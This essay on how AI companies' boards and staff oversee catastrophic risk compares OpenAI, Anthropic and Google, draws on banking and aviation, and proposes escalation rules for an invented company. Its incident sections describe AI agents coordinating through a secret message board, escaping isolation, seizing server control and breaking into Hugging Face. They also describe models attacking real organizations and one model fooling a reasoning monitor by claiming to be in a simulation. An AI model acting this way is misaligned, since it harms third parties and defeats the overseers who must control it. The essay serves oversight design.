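OpenAI has explicitly given this kind of power to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a panel of four led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member, Paul Nakasone, is a retired general who ran US Cyber Command. Altman left the committee in 2024, which observers saw as making it more independent.

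The committee's powers now rest on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed OpenAI to restructure its business in October 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter isn't on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

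In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he had to answer in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, testifying that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

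Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power and reviews models before release. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result, and he spoke only about releases. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or take a model away from OpenAI's own researchers.

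Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. When the committee delays a model, most of its members therefore also delay revenue they are responsible for as company directors. The agreements required OpenAI to name a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026. It had not done so by September, and the two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Each also runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

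The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. If it doesn't, the four part-time directors must rely on the company for nearly everything they know about it. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

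The campaign's report includes no reply from OpenAI to these criticisms. The closest is earlier testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer doesn't address the point about oversight, though it describes a sensible way to divide up research. The committee needs a few people who can read the company's evidence on its behalf and notice what is missing, even if it doesn't need a laboratory. Kolter's testimony is a better defense, since a committee that has obtained every delay it asked for may be managing without much staff, although it can only ask about problems it has heard of.

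### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

An ordinary board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee Anthropic's executives. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five members with no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose new members in consultation with Anthropic and advise the board and executives on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, is a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, reported Stubbs's appointment in October.

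Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic updates the board every quarter on reports that staff may have broken the policy, whether or not investigators have confirmed them. Directors should know if several employees complain about the same team, even if nobody can prove the complaints. When a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. Employees can take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, to a board member.

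The Trust gets regular briefings on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, though the policy sets no interval for these briefings. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison plays a major role. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, they can avoid the extra approval by treating the comparison as a supporting point. Anthropic could prevent this by letting any director or trustee call for a vote on a report.

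The Trust's greatest power is over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

A vacant seat may deprive outside directors of the majority they hold on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board in early October, before the offering. The Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive broke ties, so he would have won if the two groups had disagreed about whether to overrule him. A company that relies on outside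 directors should therefore set a deadline for filling their seats.

The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which calls the Trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the Trust can stop some company decisions, and criticized the Trust as opaque. The agreement that governs the Trust was still secret in early October.

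Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter on paper because it leaves out shareholders' interests. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), republished by ABC News, experts said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. This is a good reason to give directors numerical limits as well, because they can establish that monitoring fell below 95 percent much more easily than that a release was bad for humanity.

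The share offering in November 2026 will make the board's job harder. The prospectus identifies who can pause a release, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Nobody can know until the company misses one. Outsiders should at least learn more about the board's routine work, because US securities rules require listed companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk when they ask shareholders to elect directors.

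### Google's AGI Futures Council

Google's AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. Google says the council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of artificial general intelligence. Its subjects include technical safety and security, scientific projects and international standards. A separate forum, Google DeepMind's Launch Review, approves model releases.

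The council gives some directors a regular occasion, which many boards lack, to discuss these subjects with the people who run the company. But the council only advises, and the managers the board is supposed to oversee help write the advice. Google's description of the council doesn't mention breached limits, incidents or complaints from staff. Alphabet's directors may get this information some other way, and they still have a board's usual authority over management.

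| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | A committee of four nonprofit directors, three of them also on the company's board | The board, and trustees who elect most of it | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors |
| Regular information | Reviews before releases; no public schedule | Quarterly updates on non-compliance, every Risk Report, and briefings for the Trust | No public schedule |
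| Power to stop a release | Can require a delay or a halt | Can reject a Risk Report that leans on comparison with competitors; otherwise the board's general authority | None; it advises |
| Known use of that power | Two formal requests for delay | None known | Does not apply |

Fan and Nguyen, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. This would make arrangements like OpenAI's the norm. Such a law should also give these committees guaranteed access to staff and information, or many of them could have the weaknesses that critics see in OpenAI's.

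### How banks report risk to directors

Banks have had much longer than AI companies to work out what directors need. A bank's board approves a risk appetite statement, which sets out how much of each kind of risk the bank will take. For example, it might limit how much value the bank could lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points. Managers can run the bank as they like within these limits, but they need the board's approval to raise one. An AI company's board could approve the few limits that matter most, such as Larch's 95 percent for monitoring, and leave the rest to executives.

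A chief risk officer then checks whether the bank is staying within its limits. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking regulators, says in its 2015 corporate governance principles that this officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue, should have direct access to the board, and should be able to meet directors without other executives present. The board should also approve the officer's dismissal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has some similar duties, but the company's policy doesn't give the board a say in removing the officer. Officers may report less bad news if they can be dismissed for reporting it.

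The Basel Committee published separate principles for risk reporting, known as BCBS 239, in January 2013. During the financial crisis, many large banks had been unable to add up quickly how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. Eleven of the fourteen principles are for banks, and the other three are for their supervisors. Several carry over easily to AI:

- **Completeness:** The figures should cover every material part of the business. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report would have failed this test, because it left out the contractor platforms.
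- **Speed:** The bank must be able to produce its reports much faster in a crisis, and staff should practice doing so.
- **Usefulness:** The board decides what it needs to see, and tells managers when a report doesn't provide it.

The last of these is easy to neglect. Directors who accept whatever managers send them are letting the managers choose what the board oversees.

Even rich, closely supervised companies find these principles hard to follow. The largest banks were supposed to comply by 2016, but the Basel Committee reported in 2023 that only two of the 31 banks it had checked complied fully. An AI company whose systems change every month should expect gaps in its figures, and each report should state where they are.

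### Silicon Valley Bank's breached limits

A good report is no use if nobody has to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank took deposits that customers could withdraw at any time and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank had limits for this risk and measured itself against them. But according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure, it had been breaching its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017.

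In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank dealt with a breach by changing its model. It assumed that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which lowered the calculated risk even though the bonds and deposits had not changed. The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates, and it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. When it closed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

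The review blamed the directors for failing to hold management accountable, but also found that the full board had not received adequate information. It criticized the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for acting too slowly. The breached limits were therefore one cause among several, but they clearly show that the company measured the right danger for years without reducing it.

Larch could make the same mistake with its monitoring. If it redefined "monitored" to include the 6,100 hours that staff could still examine through ordinary activity logs, September's coverage would rise from 91 to 97.1 percent. The breach would disappear from the report while the strongest model kept working on the same cluster. The new definition might be defensible, but staff who read the logs weeks later would be too late to stop anything. Larch should report both the old and the new figure for at least a year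 after any change of method, and a change should end a breach only if the board agrees. A second breach of the same limit within a year should go to the directors automatically, with a plan and a date for ending it.

### The Boeing ruling

Directors who set up no safety reporting can be sued personally. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they consciously ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders sued the directors of Boeing, a Delaware corporation, in that state after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Judges dismiss most lawsuits of this kind early.

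In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the main claims against Boeing's directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board didn't regularly discuss it, and managers had no duty to report on it regularly. They also alleged that managers mostly gave the board favorable information. The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether the directors were liable. The directors settled that November for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

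Boeing dealt constantly with the Federal Aviation Administration, but the court didn't accept that following the regulator's rules meant the board itself was monitoring safety. By the same reasoning, an AI company's quarterly summaries to California wouldn't show that its directors were monitoring catastrophic risk.

Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, and it would struggle to argue that AI safety is a side issue when its public purpose, according to the prospectus, is responsible development. The settlement was also far larger than the $1 million penalty that SB 53 allows per violation. But the legal standard is low enough that a board would probably meet it by setting up a reporting routine in good faith, even if the routine worked badly. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies a reason to start reporting to the board, but less reason to do it well.

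### A quarterly report on one page

Larch's report for the third quarter of 2027 could look like this. The head of risk, who doesn't report to the head of research, writes it and sends it to the directors and the chief executive at the same time.

| Larch: catastrophic risk, July to September 2027 | |
|---|---|
| **Decisions for the board** | 1. Should the new research cluster stay paused until an independent check confirms at least 95 percent monitoring? 2. May staff keep using Larch R elsewhere in the meantime? |
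| **Limits** | *Breached:* monitoring of internal agents, 91 percent (limit 95; August 98). The worst system is the new cluster, at 28 percent. *Close:* Larch R scores 52 on the hacking test. Above 55 we must start building new safeguards, and we expect to pass that in October. |
| **Risks accepted by executives** | One new: use of Larch R outside the cluster, accepted by the chief executive until October 15. It ends at once if logs show interference with the monitoring. Two older acceptances end in December. |
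| **Overdue safeguards** | Two of 14. The older is 46 days late: an automatic block on new powers for agents until the safety team approves them. The engineers were moved to Larch 2. |
| **Serious incidents** | None known. We have no record of 1,100 hours of Larch R's work and can't rule one out. Safeguard failures caught before any known harm: five, up from three. |
| **Reports of non-compliance** | Three: one confirmed, one unproven, one open. The confirmed report, on September 20, warned that the monitor wasn't showing jobs on the new cluster. Nobody acted on it until the check on September 30. |
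| **Disagreement** | One of five safety committee members wants Larch R paused everywhere: "It could have changed code that other systems use, and we have no way to check." |
| **Before the next meeting** | Release of Larch 2, now two weeks later than planned. The board can delay it by a majority vote. |

Larch could have acted ten days earlier, when the employee gave the warning, and half of the 7,200 unmonitored hours came after it (360 × 10 = 3,600). Directors who see only the monitoring figure might conclude that the quarterly check worked. The directors should ask who received the warning and why it went no further.

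The board should also ask about the engineers Larch moved from a late safeguard to its next product. Because of that move, the launch has already taken some effort away from safety work, and the board may not have known that anyone had made this choice.

Most of the page reports bad news or uncertainty. Executives who want to add what went well can do so in a separate document. The directors should spend part of the meeting discussing the page with the head of risk, without other executives present, and the minutes should record what the directors asked and decided. Boeing's shareholders based much of their case on internal records showing that the board had rarely discussed safety.

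## Acting on warning signs between reviews

At Larch, the invented company, an employee warned on September 20 that the monitor wasn't showing jobs on the new research cluster, and nobody acted until a scheduled check ten days later. A company needs rules for the days between reviews, so that a warning like this reaches someone who will act on it. The rules should specify who receives alerts, how staff grade them, who can stop work without asking permission, and which events require an off-cycle review.

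### Grading alerts and stopping work

Most alerts come from automated monitors, which check AI agents' actions and written reasoning, and from ordinary security tools, which look for signs of hacking. Others come from employees or outsiders who notice a model doing something strange to their systems. All alerts should go to staff on call day and night, because agents keep working at night.

The people on call need more than one kind of expertise. A security engineer may see odd network traffic, learn that it comes from a hacking test, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A researcher may see a model cheat on a task and not think to check the network. OpenAI now pages its safety, security and research teams together for its highest-priority alerts.

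Staff should grade an alert mainly by which boundary the model crossed, because it may take days to find out whether the model did any harm. Larch could use four levels.

| Level | Example | Who hears, and how soon | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent cheats on a task inside its own test environment | The team running the job, by the next working day | Record it and count repeats |
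| 2 | An agent tries to cross a boundary and fails | On-call safety and security staff, within an hour | Pause the job if nobody can explain the event within four hours |
| 3 | An agent reaches the internet without permission, or contacts agents in other jobs | On-call staff at once; the head of risk within two hours | Pause the job and all similar jobs within 30 minutes, unless the alert is false |
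| 4 | A model enters another organization's systems, or staff can't stop a job | On-call staff at once; the chief executive within an hour; directors within two days | Stop every job that uses the model, and warn the other organization the same day |

Anyone on call at Larch can stop a job without permission, and a simple calculation supports this policy. Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 in lost computing time, while a break-in at another company costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.25 percent chance of preventing a break-in (50,000 / 20,000,000). A responder who waits until a break-in seems more likely than not is using a threshold 200 times too high. The real costs are uncertain, but they would have to be very different to justify waiting that long.

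Restarting a job should be harder than stopping it. At Larch, a restart requires written approval from someone who doesn't run the job, with an explanation of what the model did and why it isn't expected to happen again.

Responders deal with the immediate problem, while an off-cycle review asks whether the company's latest conclusions about risk still hold. Larch holds one within two weeks of any of these events:

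- a level 4 alert;
- a level 3 alert that staff can't explain within five working days;
- the discovery that a safeguard wasn't running;
- three alerts of the same kind within 30 days, even if each was minor;
- a serious incident at another company that uses its models in a similar way.

### How the warnings at OpenAI got lost

In July 2026, some OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 took part in the attack.

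The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Who at OpenAI knew, and what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
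| July 4–6 | Responders investigated a server failure and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| July 7 | The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that the message board existed or why it mattered | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| July 16–17 | Staff learned that Hugging Face had disclosed an attack | They asked Hugging Face whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
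| July 19–20 | Responders followed up a new alert and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI knew that its models were probably responsible | It published a disclosure |

The May observation was the best chance to prevent the break-in, which began 46 days later. Agents had been leaving messages for each other since May 12. OpenAI hasn't said which team made the observation or whom it told. As far as anyone knew, the agents had done no damage, so the observation would have rated low on a scale based on harm. Under Larch's scale, both the internet access and the contact between agents are level 3, so the team would have had to pause the work and tell the head of risk that day.

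By June 27, the on-call staff had most of the facts they needed. The report doesn't explain why they let the test continue, but a likely reason is that hacking tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. A useful rule would let responders clear an alert only if they could point to written permission for the activity. A test plan is very unlikely to have permitted a secret message board, so under this rule the staff would have had to stop the test. The report's word "advised" also leaves it unclear who had the authority to decide, and each shift should have one named person with that authority.

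After the server failed late on July 4, responders treated the problem mainly as a security breach. Within about two days, they removed the access the agents had gained and reported a flaw to the software's maker. But they had not dealt with why the agents were cooperating and looking for ways out. Rebuilding the server erased the message board only as a side effect. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, Universal Time, and had set up another board by that afternoon.

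The leaders handling the failure lacked information that on-call staff had found eight days earlier and another team had seen about 40 days earlier. The July 7 decision would probably have been different if restarting had required a search for earlier alerts involving the same server and approval from a specialist in model behavior. The search should have turned up the June 27 case, and the specialist would have asked why the agents were trying to get administrator access.

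When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI at first responded as a possible victim. This was natural because OpenAI was a customer, but a company that runs hacking tests should also check whether its own models could have carried out the attack. Larch's staff would compare any such disclosure with their recent alerts within a day of its release.

OpenAI's security tools raised the alarm again on July 19, at 12:03 Universal Time. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, starting at around 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. A 30-minute limit on response time would have stopped the agents before they read any of these. Responders made the link to Hugging Face the next day, after the two companies compared findings.

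Stopping everything took even longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29. A company can't be sure it has stopped a model unless it keeps a complete list of where every version is running.

These warnings are easier to recognize now than they were at the time, when staff were probably seeing many other anomalies. OpenAI's technical report concludes that with hindsight some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for June 27, when staff had already connected the alert to the message board.

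Outsiders have little independent evidence about those earlier decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their 91-page analysis therefore starts after the May observation, the June 27 decision and the server failure.

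Better escalation would not have solved every problem, because the two employees who warned about weak security months earlier had already reached executives. The right person can receive a warning and still prioritize the release date, so a default pause is safer than a duty to inform.

### Anthropic's incidents, which nobody had noticed

Anthropic found its own cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23, two days after that disclosure. Staff stopped all hacking tests that day when they saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They notified the affected organizations on July 27, though they could not immediately reach one of them, and published their findings on July 30.

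In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it with access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, knew about the mistake. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. In the incident with the most serious impact, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

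OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and misjudged them, whereas nobody at Anthropic had looked at the evidence in its records. Escalation rules can't help when no one receives the warning, but live monitoring could have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on September 9, reports that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow responder would have had time to step in.

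The July search also missed some records of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is fairly strong evidence that there were no other obvious cases, although the reviewer was a model from the same family as those under investigation.

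Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

To test this, researchers reran the Mythos 5 model from several points in its incident, adding clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. A company should therefore grade an incident again after investigating it, because the first explanation tends to rely on what the model wrote about itself.

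In response, Anthropic added more thorough monitoring, made its test environments more secure, and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual protections. It also added tests for the behavior it had missed. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Training has probably reduced the problem without removing it.

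METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period when they happened. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. This arrangement is much better suited than a one-week window to finding out whether a company missed earlier warnings.

Anthropic's stricter partner conditions would not have covered every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but it took unauthorized actions.

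### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in, but they now cover all internal use of its models with tools. According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar incident. Staff had also received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

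The new rules on stopping work deal with that problem more directly. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts can end the experiment themselves, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default unless the alert is false. Because the June alert was accurate, the new rule would have required staff to pause the test even though they had judged the activity acceptable, provided that the alert counted as severe enough.

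OpenAI wants to automate more of these decisions. In its technical report, it described work on a system that would end a test if nobody answered an alert quickly. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's systems automatically stopped a training job if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. Automatic stopping suits a clear boundary like this one but is harder to apply to deception or sabotage, where somebody usually has to interpret what the model was doing. When it released Astra, OpenAI said it had also added an alignment test that can block internal use of Astra and similar models.

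The company is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders or restart. Its planned triggers include unauthorized coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board in May. The August documents don't name the people who hold these powers. How well the restart rule works will depend on how independent the person who approves a restart is from the team that wants to continue.

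OpenAI has also set a procedure for telling the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that any employee can now flag a suspected case for safety and alignment staff to review. The reviewers put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
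| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases involving other organizations | Later, with no fixed deadline; an initial notice is possible |

Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. It's unclear whether senior leaders have to explain a refusal.

The six incidents disclosed that day included models uploading files to public websites without asking, and others using an internal server to exchange answers between separate training tasks. The earliest had happened the previous October, about 11 months before. The new deadlines would be a large improvement on that delay. But a case like Hugging Face would probably go on the track without a deadline, and the statutory deadlines for reporting incidents leave out many such cases, so OpenAI should at least promise an initial notice within a fixed time.

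Fried and Sabin also noted that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the incidents resulted from both weak controls and models advancing faster than the company expected. If so, escalation rules are a backup to basic controls, and a company that relies on them heavily should fix its controls first.

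### How aviation collects warnings

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Within OpenAI, similar knowledge didn't get from one team to another.

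The accident helped persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fund the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. Under the FAA's rules, a pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, as long as it didn't involve a crime or an accident.

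The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has since made this approach part of its rules. Its Annex 19 requires countries to set up mandatory and voluntary reporting systems and to protect the information people provide. Airlines must also run a safety management system, which includes looking for hazards before they cause accidents.

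Many US airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA describes in its Advisory Circular 120-66. Employees report safety problems, including their own errors, to an event review committee. The committee normally has one member from the airline's management, one from the employees' union and one from the FAA. They try to agree on what caused each problem and how to correct it. The program's protection for employees who report doesn't cover deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, drug or alcohol use, or false reports.

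California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but a responder who wrongly cleared an alert needs a different protection. That person may be the first to realize the mistake, and will be slower to admit it if doing so could end their career. An AI company could copy the review committee by including a safety specialist, a representative elected by the research staff, and someone from outside the company. Anthropic described its July review as following a "blameless postmortem culture". This has the same purpose, but a written guarantee is safer for an employee to rely on.

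Airlines also look for dangers that nobody reports. ICAO requires operators of airplanes heavier than 27 metric tons to analyze flight data routinely, with safeguards for the people it comes from. In the United States, the FAA's Advisory Circular 120-82 describes a voluntary program in which software searches recordings from ordinary flights for events such as descending too fast. Analysts work mostly with anonymous data. When they need to ask a crew what happened, a "gatekeeper", normally from the pilots' union, contacts the crew for them.

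In a 1997 report, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs, described a hazard that one airline caught this way. Its flight data showed an unusual number of fast descents toward one runway at a US airport. The airline investigated and found that the air traffic control procedure was making pilots descend more steeply than normal. It told the FAA, which changed the approach. No single flight had seemed alarming enough to prompt that change. Because the pilots were following instructions, reviewing the flights one at a time might have led only to advice to fly more carefully.

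OpenAI had data of this kind but didn't analyze it in time. After the break-in, it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that unauthorized communication between agents and attempts to probe the systems around them had both become more frequent during the run. A weekly chart might have shown this in May or June. OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their board. A group that met monthly to study trends could have noticed that impossible tasks were producing the worst behavior, and removed them or given the agents a safe way to give up.

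### Too many alerts, or too little surprise

A company that escalates every warning sign will soon overwhelm its staff. During the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

Suppose agents at Larch finish 40,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them, producing 400 false alarms. If two other tasks involve serious misbehavior and the monitor flags both, only about one alert in 200 is real. A reviewer who has read 150 harmless alerts will probably not read the next one very carefully.

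A second automated check that dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the serious cases would leave staff with about 22 alerts a day to read, of which one in 12 would be serious. It would also dismiss one serious case every five days, on average. OpenAI uses several stages like this. Simple detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.

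What a model writes can cause mistakes in the later stages. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning on the records of its incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's convincing claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behavior reliably. Larch should therefore have at least one check that looks only at what the model did.

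The opposite failure is to get used to a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA engineers had seen damaged seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters on earlier flights and had gradually come to treat the damage as acceptable, until a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

Even with its data programs, aviation can still fail to act on warning signs. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that helicopters and airliners had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other there 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about twice a month. The FAA had access to the data but hadn't acted on the pattern.

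OpenAI shows signs of the same habit. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". If staff had often seen agents cheat or look for ways around restrictions, the message board may have seemed like one more example.

The usual fix for one of these failures makes the other worse. Staff reduce the number of alerts by marking certain kinds as known and harmless, but this also leads people to stop noticing them. Escalating every repeat prevents this but produces too many alerts again.

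Larch can reduce the conflict by grouping repeated alerts into one case, so that 40 similar events take up one meeting. Staff may hide a type of alert for up to 30 days, but the system keeps counting the hidden alerts. If the count rises from 10 one month to 40 the next, someone has to investigate, even if staff had good reasons for clearing each alert. The investigator should come from another team so that the people who cleared the earlier alerts don't have to decide whether they were wrong.

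## Checking that the routine is followed

Anyone checking the routine should ask separately whether the company followed its procedure and whether its judgment was sound, because either can fail without the other. In 2024, Anthropic broke its own rule by finishing its evaluations three days late, but the delay probably added no danger. It published its first Risk Report promptly, in February 2026, the same month it adopted the policy requiring one, but the risk rating was too low because nobody had noticed that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms.

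An auditor with no background in AI can answer most procedural questions by reading dated records. Checking a company's judgment requires specialists who can test the model and challenge the company's reasoning. Companies will probably be more comfortable with the procedural check, since they write the procedure themselves.

### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, divides the people who deal with a company's risks into three lines. Larch, the invented company whose monitoring missed a new research cluster in September 2027, could apply the model like this.

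| Line | Who it is at Larch | Its job in the September failure |
|---|---|---|
| Those who run the risk | The research teams that operate the agents | Connect the new cluster to the monitor before using it |
| Those who oversee the risk | The head of risk and the safety committee | Check coverage, and respond to the employee who warned about the gap |
| Independent audit | An internal auditor who reports to the board | Find out why nobody acted on the warning for ten days, and whether the quarterly check covers every system |

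The auditor doesn't repair the monitor or set its limits, because they would then have to judge their own work. The other two lines are harder to keep separate at an AI company, where the person who understands a safeguard best is often the one who built it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both carries out and interprets the policy, which is one reason to have someone less involved check the result.

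Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued for this third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He wrote that dangerous abilities can emerge unnoticed, and that AI companies didn't seem to follow established risk management practices. Internal auditors could identify practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

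Schuett also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that audits depend on auditors who can recognize bad practices. A company can reduce the risk of this control by letting the board hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. The shortage of expertise is harder to fix because few people understand both auditing and the training of frontier models. A small permanent team that brings in outside specialists for particular audits is probably the best arrangement available now.

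Internal audit reports usually stay inside the company, so they can reassure directors but not the public. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't specify who does them or how independent the reviewers are.

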